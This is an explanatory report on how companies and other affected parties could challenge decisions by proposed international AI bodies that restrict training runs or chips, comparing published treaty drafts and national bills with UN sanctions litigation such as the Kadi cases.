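# How affected parties could contest decisions by international bodies that restrict AI development or compute

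## What would an international AI body decide, and who would want to contest it?

An international AI body would be an organisation that states create by agreement and give the power to restrict AI training, AI research, or the specialised chips that both depend on. No such body exists as of December 2026, but several published treaty drafts would create one with power to forbid the largest training runs, approve or refuse others, and decide where owners may keep their AI chips. A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that turns data into a working model. The developer has probably hired staff and booked machines by the time the body refuses a run, so a refusal can cost it a lot of money, and it may well think the body has its facts wrong. Most of what lawyers know about such disputes comes from other institutions, above all the United Nations Security Council and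 its sanctions lists.

Governments have so far produced statements, talks and bills. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The call is not binding, and the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Four days later the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI risks and a channel for AI incidents, and China confirmed both, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). These steps fall short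 of a treaty, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls arms control for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Britain the MP Alex Sobel, and in the United States Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, have proposed bills to ban superintelligence, roughly AI that could overpower the people meant to control it. Both bills would also commit the government to seek international agreements. The British government has said that a ban is not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), and the American bill faces long odds in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen.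 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Britain wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### The decisions and who bears them

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the September call with Finland's president, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. A body limited to standard-setting, verification and convening would not order any company to stop anything. The treaty drafts would give a body more power than that, which increases the need for a way to contest its decisions.

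Some of those decisions would be individual, meaning that they name a party or a project. Examples are a listing, which puts a party on a list that triggers restrictions, and a refusal to allow a training run. Others would be general rules that bind everyone in a class. For example, a FLOP threshold limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses, and a list of allowed techniques limits what researchers may try. Emergency changes can take either form, but the body makes them before anyone has had much chance to object.

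| Decision | Who bears it first | Who feels it next |
|---|---|---|
| Listing a company or data centre | The named firm | Its customers, lenders and suppliers |
| Refusing a training run | The developer | The data-centre owner with booked capacity; users waiting for the model |
| Ordering a pause | The developer | Users, if the order covers models already in service |
| Blocking a chip transfer | The seller and the buyer | The chip maker; the buyer's state, which may be outside the treaty |
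| Requiring surrender of hardware | The data-centre owner | Tenants who rent the machines; lenders who took the chips as security |
| Setting a FLOP threshold | Developers near or above the line | Chip makers, through lower demand |
| Limiting research techniques | Researchers, including academic ones | Developers who build on their work |
| Changing a rule in an emergency | Anyone with a run under way | Everyone who planned by the old rule |

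The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that the British non-profit ControlAI wrote for Sobel's bill, contains national versions of most of these powers. The home secretary may designate a supplier of computing power as a regulated provider, which then has to record who uses its capacity. The home secretary may also give a developer a suspension notice if she or he reasonably believes that the developer is breaking the law or is likely to, and that the activity risks contributing to superintelligence. The notice runs until the home secretary withdraws it or its stated period ends, and the draft sets no maximum period. An emergency direction can apply to a developer who has broken no rule. It lasts up to six months, and the home secretary can renew it for six months at a time after giving Parliament reasons.

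General rules are harder to contest, at least until somebody applies them. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^25 operations. A developer who thinks the cap is too low disagrees with the policy, as does every other developer near the limit, and changing it would normally require negotiations between states. But suppose an inspector estimates that one run used 1.2 × 10^25 operations, while the developer's logs record 0.9 × 10^25. They disagree about a fact, or perhaps about whether failed attempts and later fine-tuning count towards the total. A reviewer could settle that dispute without changing the cap.

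Definitions produce the same sort of dispute. ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A very capable AI research assistant with no means of overpowering a state might meet the bill's definition but not ControlAI's, and its developer would have good reason to contest how it was classified.

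People who live with the risk of a dangerous model are also affected parties in the ordinary sense, and they might want to contest its approval as much as a developer would want to contest a refusal. Sanctions law offers little help with such challenges because it developed around people who wanted to be removed from sanctions lists.

### How a decision reaches a company

International law mostly binds states, and it usually affects a company only after a state has acted. UN Security Council sanctions work this way. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) starts from two articles of the UN Charter. Article 25 obliges member states to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over their other international agreements. When the Council or one of its committees adds a name to a sanctions list, states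 put the listing into effect through their own law (in the European Union, through an EU regulation), and banks freeze the listed party's accounts under that law.

An AI treaty would need its own version of Article 25 of the UN Charter, a clause in which the parties promise to enforce the body's decisions. Article 103 would apply only if the Security Council itself took the decision. Each party would also need national powers to enforce the decisions. If the body refused a training run in London, the treaty would oblige the United Kingdom to prevent it. If ControlAI's draft were law, the home secretary might do so by giving the developer a suspension notice, which it would be a crime to ignore. But the conditions for a suspension notice don't mention international decisions. The home secretary would still need a reasonable belief about a breach and a risk, and the body's refusal would not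 prove either. Unless Parliament wrote the body's decisions into the statute, the developer could contest the notice on that ground.

Even the modest US-China incident channel would depend on domestic reporting rules. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Until then, each government would have promised to share information that it cannot require its own companies to provide.

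Private firms can also enforce a decision beyond what any state ordered. Biersteker and van den Herik note that private actors apply UN lists too, and may keep holding a listing against someone after the UN has removed it. A cloud provider or chip seller could easily do the same to an AI developer after the restrictions on it were lifted.

### Three places to aim a challenge

The most obvious place to bring a challenge is the body itself, since only the body can withdraw its decision everywhere at once. Whether a company can do so depends on the treaty. Individuals have no standing before the Security Council or its sanctions committees, and international organisations are usually immune from suit in national courts. There may also be no international body to challenge. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti argues for a coalition of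 states that ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else builds it, and he says this does not mean a global regulator. Under his design, every challenge would have to go to a state.

A company can generally ask the courts of a state that enforces a restriction to strike down the national measure, as the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi did in the EU's courts after the UN put him on a sanctions list. But a national court has no power over the international decision. If the company wins, the treaty still obliges the state to enforce a restriction that its own courts forbid. A developer with chips in five countries may also need to win a separate case in each.

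Finally, the company's own government could take up the case. International lawyers use the term diplomatic protection for a state's claim against another state for wronging one of its nationals. The claim belongs to the state, which is generally free under international law to refuse to bring it, and the company must normally have first tried the courts of the country it is complaining about. A company generally has the nationality of the country where it was incorporated, whoever owns its shares. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim against Spain over losses to Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. That rule could be an obstacle for an AI developer that holds its data centres through foreign subsidiaries. The law is less settled on claims against international organisations.

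UN practice shows how much depends on the government's goodwill. From 2002 a listed person could ask their state of citizenship or residence to raise the matter with the state that had proposed the listing, and if the two agreed, they could ask the committee or the Council for a review. This was a diplomatic request, but like a formal legal claim, it required a state's help. As Biersteker and van den Herik point out, it failed people whose own state was reluctant to act, and in 2006 the Council opened a channel for direct requests. An AI developer could easily be in the same position, because its own government might have voted for the restriction and now be enforcing it. A buyer of chips in a country outside the treaty may have a government that is eager to complain, but that government has no vote in the body and perhaps no treaty clause to complain under.

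### What a review can do

Standing is the right to bring a challenge before a given court or review body. The developer named in a refusal has the strongest claim to standing. The owner of the half-empty data centre has a weaker one, and a researcher who objects to a general rule may have none, since courts often expect challengers to show that a measure affects them in particular. Most challengers to AI decisions would be companies, which adds a complication. The UN's best-developed review procedure accepts petitions from entities, but Biersteker and van den Herik find that it is more tailored to individuals and that it is unclear who may speak for an entity.

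In a legality review, the reviewer checks whether the body had the power to refuse the training run, followed its procedure and gave reasons that its evidence could support. In a merits review, the reviewer decides afresh whether the run should go ahead. The difference is large for AI, because a refusal may rest on a prediction about what a model that nobody has trained yet will be able to do. Judges can tell whether the body considered the right things, but few could say whether its prediction was right, so merits review would probably need technical experts on the panel.

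An effective remedy is a review that can end or repair a wrongful measure. Biersteker and van den Herik say this requires, in principle, an authority that can make the final decision and is separate from the one that imposed the measure. Timing also matters, because once some penalties have been carried out, a successful appeal could bring compensation at best. Under ControlAI's draft, a court that convicts a developer of building superintelligence must order the relevant models and hardware forfeited and, unless they are needed as evidence, destroyed. Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty", which would dissolve the company.

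An important question is whether a challenge has suspensive effect, which puts the restriction on hold while the challenge is heard. Pausing an order to destroy hardware does little harm, since inspectors can seal the chips and wait. Pausing a restriction on a training run could make the restriction useless, because the run might finish before the hearing does. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that British MPs heard evidence that some models cannot reliably be recalled once they have been widely copied. But if the restriction stays in force, a developer who waits a year for a correct ruling may have lost the market by then. Fast hearings would ease this conflict somewhat, though they leave the reviewer less time to understand the technical evidence.

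### The elements of a fair procedure

Biersteker and van den Herik divide a fair procedure between the body that makes a listing and whoever reviews it. From the listing body they want:

- clear and precise criteria
- a detailed statement of reasons
- clear standards of evidence
- notice to the party, and access to the body itself
- periodic assessment of whether the listing still makes sense.

Delisting, the removal of a party from the list, calls for:

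- access to a separate reviewer, independent of the body that made the listing
- a fair hearing
- an impartial review of the facts
- a binding decision
- a periodic review of the full list by that reviewer.

The two halves depend on each other. A company cannot argue that it fails to meet a criterion that nobody wrote down, and it can make little use of a hearing if it does not know the case against it. The two scholars also accept that the right to an effective remedy can be met in different ways in different settings, so an AI body would not have to copy the UN item by item. Periodic assessment probably matters more for AI than for most sanctions, because a threshold or a worry about one type of chip can quickly go out of date.

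Clear criteria and open evidence would be hard to provide. The Security Council is reluctant to fix criteria for delisting because they could interfere with mediation in a conflict. An AI body would be reluctant for a different reason, because a precise test of dangerousness shows developers how to stay just under it. ControlAI's draft already protects its tests by allowing an inspector to examine a model without letting the developer watch or record, and by allowing the home secretary to release only high-level conclusions. An emergency direction must state the evidence or assessment behind it, but a developer could still learn that its model had failed without learning how, which would make the finding very difficult to answer.

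The same draft has much of what the two lists include on listing, but almost none of what they include on delisting. The criteria for designation are loose, but a supplier of computing power receives notice of its designation with reasons, and the home secretary must review the register at least every twelve months. The draft has no appeal clause, so a supplier would have to seek judicial review in the ordinary courts, which mostly covers whether the decision was lawful. The home secretary can add a supplier to the register unilaterally but needs Parliament's approval to remove it.

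## What do published AI treaty proposals offer the parties they restrict?

A company can usually seek judicial review even if a national law has no appeal clause, but a treaty body has no ordinary courts above it. If the treaty doesn't include a way to challenge the body's decisions, there is normally none at the international level.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published an annotated draft treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. The draft specifies who may refuse permission for a training run and how. A company could itself ask where the limits on research lie and request changes to them. For nearly everything else, it would need a government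 to complain on its behalf to a council that initially consists of the United States and China.

### What the MIRI draft restricts

The draft creates an Executive Council, which decides policy, and a Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work under a Director-General whom the Council appoints and can recall. The Council's two founding members may admit others. The Council decides by consensus, and any one member can veto the technical body's decisions.

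States would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers would need permission for smaller runs unless they were below 10^22. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10^22. They also count 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, so the ban would cover a scale of training that many companies had reached.

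Some of the definitions settle likely disputes in advance, mostly against the developer. Fine-tuning counts as training, and so do large searches over settings if they update the model. The draft counts operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher number. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that the developer was trying to create superintelligence, and the draft has no procedure for rebutting this.

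The developer must seek permission through its government, which reports the planned run to the technical body with all the training code and data and an estimate of the operations. The technical body may refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must also approve the run in writing. They check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list, but either side can also withhold approval or demand changes, and the draft does not limit the grounds for doing so. The inspectors have no deadline and do not have to give reasons.

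During training, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue. It can also cover a whole class of training runs, so a developer could have to stop because of capabilities or behaviors seen in another company's model.

A pause order would be easier to reverse than an inspector's refusal of a run. The technical body issues the pause, so either the United States or China could veto it alone. But an inspector who refuses a run acts for a state, and nobody can veto the refusal. The vetoes also favour American and Chinese developers, because their governments hold them.

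A developer might also worry about secrecy. Inspectors may not remove data from the site, and the technical body must log access and guard against copying. But it must also pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based. An inspector's refusal could therefore help a competitor from the inspector's own country, whatever the inspector's motive.

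Under the agreement, parties would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues do not consider very onerous because cloud customers already work that way. The technical body would have to approve each transfer of chips and could order owners to consolidate them further. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the body could not verify, even if the only reason was inadequate verification methods. According to the commentary, the American government could take chips for public use if it paid compensation, as the Fifth Amendment requires, but the articles themselves do not require compensation.

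If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could also immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so the United States or China alone could end it. This is a useful check on a hasty rule, but 30 days is long compared with many training runs. By MIRI's estimates, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days. The draft has no transitional rule for runs already under way, and it doesn't settle whether the Director-General could reissue a change that had lapsed.

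### Where a complaint goes

Article XI, on dispute resolution, works as follows:

1. A state that belongs to the agreement notifies another member state of its concern, and shares the concern with the Director-General and the Council.
2. The other state acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If that does not resolve the issue, the complaining state may ask the Council to help adjudicate it. It may also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site.
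4. The Council shares relevant information. It may have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, which can include force.

This procedure would suit a government that suspects another of cheating, but it would work badly for a developer that was wrongly refused. A state may raise any concern about how the agreement works in practice, but the steps that follow assume that another state can answer it. If the technical body made the mistake, no state is obviously responsible. The measures in the last step all target whoever broke the agreement. The article gives the Council no express power to lift a pause, overrule an inspector or compensate a company. It also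 sets no deadline for the Council, although it does for the states before it.

Scher and colleagues borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention when they wrote Article XI. The convention's dispute clause, in Lewik's copy of the text, also covers disputes between a state and the organisation, and lets the two sides go to the International Court of Justice if both agree. Article XI has neither provision. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, the notes to an earlier version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, explains that the draft halved the convention's ten-day limit for clarifications because digital developments spread so quickly.

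Article I commits the parties to dispute resolution so that they take fewer unnecessary Protective Actions against each other. Scher and colleagues hope that states will wait for a ruling before acting alone if the process takes only hours or days. They were trying to prevent a crisis between governments and probably weren't thinking about complaints from companies that had lost a training slot.

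Private parties can approach the technical body directly in two other cases. Its Research Controls division must answer questions from researchers and organisations about what counts as restricted research, and it may change the boundaries at their request. A researcher could use this to avoid breaking the rules by accident, or to argue that a category is too wide. But no provision requires the division to give reasons for rejecting a request. People who report violations, such as an engineer who knows of hidden chips, can also go straight to the technical body, and they have much stronger rights, including confidential channels, protection against retaliation and offers of asylum. The owner of wrongly blocked chips would have to persuade a government to act.

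Some companies might have no government that could complain on their behalf. A buyer in a country outside the agreement would face a presumption that the technical body will deny it AI chips, and its government could not use Article XI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips in AI hardware, and the agreement would let the Council cap annual production. Yet Scher and colleagues expect Taiwan to follow the agreement through separate arrangements or declarations, without joining it. Unless those arrangements gave Taiwan a right to complain, no government could complain for TSMC, one of the companies the agreement would affect most.

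### A refused training run

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train a Portuguese-language model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Brazil has joined the agreement but is not on the Council. The run is half the size of the smallest prohibited run and would take about six days on 1,000 H100s. Brazil reports it to the technical body and hands over the code and data. The American inspector signs, but the Chinese inspector refuses because he thinks one of the company's training methods is missing from the approved list. The company says the method is a trivial variant of one on the list.

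A technical expert could probably settle this in an afternoon, but the company has no standing to request an expert. It can ask the Research Controls division whether the method counts as restricted research. A favourable answer might embarrass the inspector, but he could still withhold his signature. If the model had a medical or similar use, the Director-General could authorise an exception, but either Council member could veto it. A general language model probably would not qualify.

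The company's remaining option is to persuade Brazil to complain. If Brazil agrees, it notifies China, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify. China can reply that its inspector used a power granted by Article IV. Brazil would find this hard to answer, since the article sets no conditions that a refusal must meet. The five days are also nearly as long as the run itself.

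Brazil then goes to the Council. The Council's members are the two states whose inspectors could refuse the run, and the draft does not require a member to step aside when its own conduct is in question. Since the Council needs consensus, China would have to agree that it was wrong. The United States could support Brazil, but its veto applies to the technical body's decisions and cannot replace China's agreement. Even if both members found a violation, Article XI would not expressly allow them to approve the run.

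Brazil might still succeed through diplomacy, since China could tell its inspector to sign as a favour or in return for something else. A large country on good terms with China would have a better chance than a small one, and the merits of the company's argument might hardly matter.

The company could also sue in Brazil if a Brazilian agency had issued an order against it, but winning would put Brazil in breach of the agreement.

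### Protective Actions and amendments

Article XII allows member states to take Protective Actions when there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These can include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on hardware. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

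Suppose a foreign intelligence service estimates that a data centre has passed 10^24 FLOP without authorisation, while the operator's logs show 8 × 10^23. If other states believe the estimate, they may also presume that the operator was trying to build superintelligence, even though the dispute is only about a measurement. The operator has no right to show its logs to a neutral reviewer before any action begins.

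The Council automatically reviews every Protective Action after it has started. The draft provides no other automatic review of a restrictive measure on a named target. If the Council finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the measures listed in Article XI against the state responsible, such as calling for sanctions, but the owner of a destroyed data centre would have no claim to compensation. The two states on the Council are among those most able to take such actions, and they would be reviewing their own.

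A state that thinks the rules themselves are wrong can recommend an amendment under Article XIV. The Council must consider the recommendation but need not adopt it, and an amendment takes effect when the Council's members agree to it. All parties may attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues say that careful review is warranted partly because overzealous officials could otherwise impose misguided restrictions with little benefit. They guard against this by requiring the Council's members to agree, which protects American and Chinese interests better than anyone else's.

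A state's withdrawal from the agreement would not help its developers either. The state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove its covered chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. It could still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

### The earlier web draft

An earlier version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spread power more widely. It is published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency modelled on the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Article III* of the draft includes a Conference of the Parties in which every member state has a vote. The two versions differ just as much in other provisions.

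| Question | Earlier web draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP? | The agency | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse |
| What if nobody answers? | The run has approval after 30 days, unless the agency extends the period | The run cannot start |
| Who sits on the Council? | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China, plus any states they admit |
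| How does the Council vote? | Mostly by majority | By consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions |
| When do all the parties meet? | At least once a year | Every three years |
| Who can propose an amendment? | Any party, though a third of them must support considering it | The Council; other parties may send it recommendations |

Under the web draft's *Article IV*, the agency may extend its review of a run as often as it likes, but states may appeal excessive delays to the Director or the Council. Companies cannot appeal, and the right does not cover refusals. Still, the Brazilian company would be better off under this version, because the agency would have to respond within 30 days or ask for more time, Brazil might hold a seat on the Council, and China could lose a vote there.

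Amendments were harder to pass in the earlier web version, where *Article XIV* required all parties to accept a change to the main text. If the Council recommended the change, it took effect after 90 days unless a state rejected it. Any state, even a small one, could therefore block stricter terms in the main text, although the agency could still tighten definitions and methods with a majority on the Council.

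Scher and colleagues write that the later draft concentrates power because no AI agreement could work without the United States and China, and because an agreement can respond faster if fewer parties have to approve changes. These are reasonable arguments about getting an agreement signed and keeping it up to date, but they do not explain why the right to appeal against delay was removed. The commentary on the later Article IV does not mention the removal.

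### Other proposals

Other drafts offer companies less. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states would hold a review conference at least once a year to make sure enforcement was adequate and to discuss changes in AI. They would also set up a hotline for AI dangers and protect people who report unlawful or dangerous development. A developer that thought the cap was too low could ask its government to bring this up at the conference, but a meeting meant to check enforcement is more likely to focus on states that have been too lenient.

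*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The paper also reviews earlier proposals. A summary of the paper, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, lists five processes that the review covers: scientific consensus, standardisation, auditing, verification and incentives. The list does not include dispute settlement, but audits would give developers specific findings to dispute.

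*A Narrow Path* (2024), ControlAI's longer plan, does propose a court, the International AI Tribunal. It would solve the problem of states judging themselves if its judges were independent. Whether it would help the Brazilian company depends on who may bring a case, since many international courts accept cases only from states.

The national bills leave companies in a better position, even without appeal clauses. A British developer could seek judicial review. In the United States, a company fighting an agency over the Sanders and Casar bill could probably rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally lets people sue over a federal agency's final decision if it harms them and Congress has not ruled out such suits.

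### Omission or refusal?

Scher and colleagues never argue that companies should be unable to challenge a decision, so these gaps should not be read as a considered rejection of appeals. They present their text as an example, leave many details to unwritten annexes, and expect governments and experts to negotiate the final version. The introduction to the web draft says that the people who wrote it are "not well-versed in international law". A lawyer for a chip company could reasonably propose an appeals annex without contradicting anything Scher and colleagues have said.

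Other choices do look deliberate and would be harder to change. Each Council member's veto is central to the draft, and so is the power of American and Chinese inspectors to refuse a run. If an independent reviewer could overrule an inspector, each country would lose part of what it gets from the agreement, the certainty that no sizeable run starts without its consent. Scher and colleagues also chose numerical limits partly to prevent disputes about vague wording. A cap of 10^24 FLOP does prevent them, at least when everyone agrees on the count, but words such as "worrisome" remain open to dispute.

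The draft would allow a modest form of review without amendment. The technical body has a Legal and Compliance division, whose duties the draft does not specify, and the Director-General may create new divisions. Either that division or a new one could hear companies' complaints about pause orders and blocked chip transfers. It could not overrule the Council or an inspector, and the Director-General could disband it at any time.

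## What did courts do when UN sanctions could not be appealed?

A developer with no right to a hearing under the treaty would probably sue a state that enforces the decision. The people and companies on the first UN sanctions lists had no such right either, and from 2001 they sued in Europe, North America and Turkey. Several won, but the courts could only strike down or criticise what a state had done, and the restrictions often lasted until the UN removed the winner's name from its list.

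### The legal bind

The Security Council first listed an individual in April 2000, when it named Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban. Biersteker and van den Herik write that nobody on a list could ask for removal at that point. UN officials had assumed the targets would be prominent political figures, and one later said that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". After the attacks of September 2001, the committee responsible for al-Qaida and the Taliban added many more names, including businessmen and charities. Lawyers call it the 1267 committee, after the resolution that created it.

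When the UN Security Council added a person to its sanctions list, states had to freeze that person's money, because Articles 25 and 103 of the UN Charter put the Council's decisions ahead of the states' human-rights treaties. A state that gave the person a hearing and released the money broke the Charter, but freezing the money without a hearing might break the European Convention on Human Rights.

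When obligations conflict, Article 103 ranks the UN Charter only above those "under any other international agreement". A constitution is not an international agreement, so a court that applies one has more freedom to depart from the Charter than a court that applies a human-rights treaty. The EU's founding treaties are also international agreements, but the EU's highest court treats them as a constitution, which mattered a great deal in its best-known sanctions case.

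### Kadi's first case

The 1267 committee listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on 17 October 2001 at the request of the United States, which had put him on its own terrorism list five days earlier. On 19 October the European Commission added him to the EU's list, which froze his assets there. Nobody gave him the evidence. In December he asked the EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, to annul the EU measure, arguing that it breached his rights to be heard, to property and to effective judicial review.

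The court dismissed Kadi's claim in September 2005. It reasoned that the EU had no choice in how to carry out the UN resolution, so reviewing the EU regulation would mean indirectly reviewing the Security Council's decision. The court said it could still check the resolution against jus cogens, the few rules of international law that bind everyone without exception, such as the ban on torture. It found no breach of those rules and held that the gap in his judicial protection did not violate them either.

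Kadi appealed, as did Al Barakaat, a Swedish foundation that the UN had listed in November 2001. In *Kadi v Council & Commission* (2008), the European Court of Justice ruled for both. The court said it could review the EU regulation but not the UN resolution. It held that every EU act must respect fundamental rights and that no international agreement can change that. It added that the UN Charter lets each member choose how to put resolutions into effect, and that a judgment against the regulation would not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law.

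The Commission argued that the court should not intervene as long as listed people had an acceptable chance to be heard within the UN. By then they could send a removal request directly to a UN office called the Focal Point. The court found this procedure "in essence diplomatic and intergovernmental". The applicant could not take part or send a representative, any member of the committee could veto removal, and the committee did not have to give reasons for refusing.

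The court accepted that the authorities need not warn someone before first listing them, because an asset freeze depends on surprise. But they must give their reasons when they list the person or as soon as possible afterwards. The EU Council, which represents the member states' governments, had given no evidence to Kadi, Al Barakaat or the court. The court held that it therefore could not carry out its review, and that this itself breached their right to an effective remedy. It also accepted that freezing terrorism suspects' assets can be a justified limit on property rights, but not if the owner has no chance to respond.

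The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could fix the procedure. It did not release the money immediately, because Kadi and Al Barakaat might have moved it out of reach and the listings might still have proved justified on the merits.

### Kadi's second case

The EU used almost all of that time. In October 2008 the chairman of the UN committee released a summary, about a page long, of the reasons for listing Kadi. The Commission forwarded it to him and gave him 19 days to comment. He sent documents showing that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had each dropped a criminal case against him, and he asked for the evidence. The Commission kept him on the list. Its new regulation took effect on 3 December, three months after the judgment, and applied retroactively from May 2002.

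Kadi sued again, and in 2010 the General Court annulled the new regulation. The court found that the Commission had respected his rights only formally and superficially, because it believed it was bound by the UN committee's findings and never considered questioning them. The Commission, the EU Council and the United Kingdom appealed, and 13 other member states supported them.

The European Court of Justice's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013) dismissed the appeals but corrected the General Court on one point. The General Court had faulted the Commission for not disclosing the evidence behind the summary, but the Commission had never had it. The Court of Justice held that an authority does not breach anyone's rights merely by failing to disclose what it does not have. The authority may still lose the case, because it must prove its reasons if the listed person disputes them.

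The judgment set out in detail what the EU owes a listed person:

- The authority must give the person at least the UN's summary of reasons, let the person respond, and examine carefully and impartially whether the reasons are well founded.
- The reasons must be individual, specific and concrete.
- In court, the authority has to show that its reasons are well founded. The listed person does not have to prove a negative.
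- The court may ask for evidence, secret or not. If the authority cannot supply it, the court decides on the material it has.
- The court also decides whether secrecy is justified. If it is not and the authority still refuses disclosure, the court ignores the secret material. If it is, the court may consider giving the person a summary, and must ask how far the evidence can be trusted when the person could not answer it.

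One reason is enough to uphold a listing if it is specific, backed by evidence and serious enough by itself. The court found that none of the five allegations against Kadi met this standard.

| Allegation in the UN summary | Specific enough? | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| He helped found and direct a charitable foundation with links to al-Qaida | Yes | No evidence of the links |
| In 1992 he hired a man with ties to Osama bin Laden to run its European offices | Yes | Perhaps enough for a listing in 2002, but too old to justify keeping him listed in 2008 |
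| A militant leader said in 1995 that the foundation supported fighters in Bosnia | Yes | No means of checking the statement |
| He was a major shareholder in a Bosnian bank where people may have planned an attack | Yes | No evidence of the planning sessions |
| He owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists | No | No firms, dates or extremists named |

Formally, the court was reviewing only the EU's regulation. But all five allegations came from the UN committee, and European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) observes that the court may have moved further than the General Court towards reviewing the basis for the UN's own decision. It is hard to see how the court could have avoided this, since the Commission had added no reasons of its own for it to review.

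By the time Kadi won, the UN had removed him from its list. It did this in 2012 on the recommendation of the Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal from the al-Qaida list. The court thought annulment could still restore his reputation or give him some reparation. But he had been on the UN list for about eleven years, and two earlier judgments in his favour had not ended the EU's freeze on his assets.

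### How other courts answered

Other courts helped listed people in ways that raised fewer questions about the Security Council's authority. Some focused on what the state had done beyond its UN duties, and others on what its parliament had authorised.

The UN placed Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a married couple in Belgium, under an asset freeze and a travel ban after Belgium submitted their names. In 2005 a Brussels court ordered Belgium to ask for their removal from the sanctions list. Belgium asked, but the UN sanctions committee kept them on it. The couple then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. In *Sayadi and Vinck v. Belgium* (2008), it found that Belgium had violated their freedom of movement and unlawfully attacked their honour and reputation. Belgium had submitted their names before finishing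 its criminal investigation, which ended without a trial. The Human Rights Committee could not order the couple's removal from the list, so it said Belgium must do all it could to get them removed. The UN removed them in 2009.

In *HM Treasury v Ahmed* (2010), the UK Supreme Court limited ministers' power to implement UN sanctions. The government had frozen assets through orders under the United Nations Act 1946, which allows ministers to carry out Security Council decisions without a new statute. The court held that the Act's general wording did not authorise ministers to override basic rights. It struck down one order because its test of reasonable suspicion went further than the UN resolution required, and the central part of another because people on the UN's list could not effectively challenge their listing in court. The applicants gained little, since Parliament passed emergency legislation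 within about two weeks to keep assets frozen under the first order, and the EU regulation still covered people on the UN's list. Two of the parties, Mohammed al-Ghabra and Hani Youssef, also appear in Biersteker and van den Herik's list of cases, for separate cases that ended in 2016.

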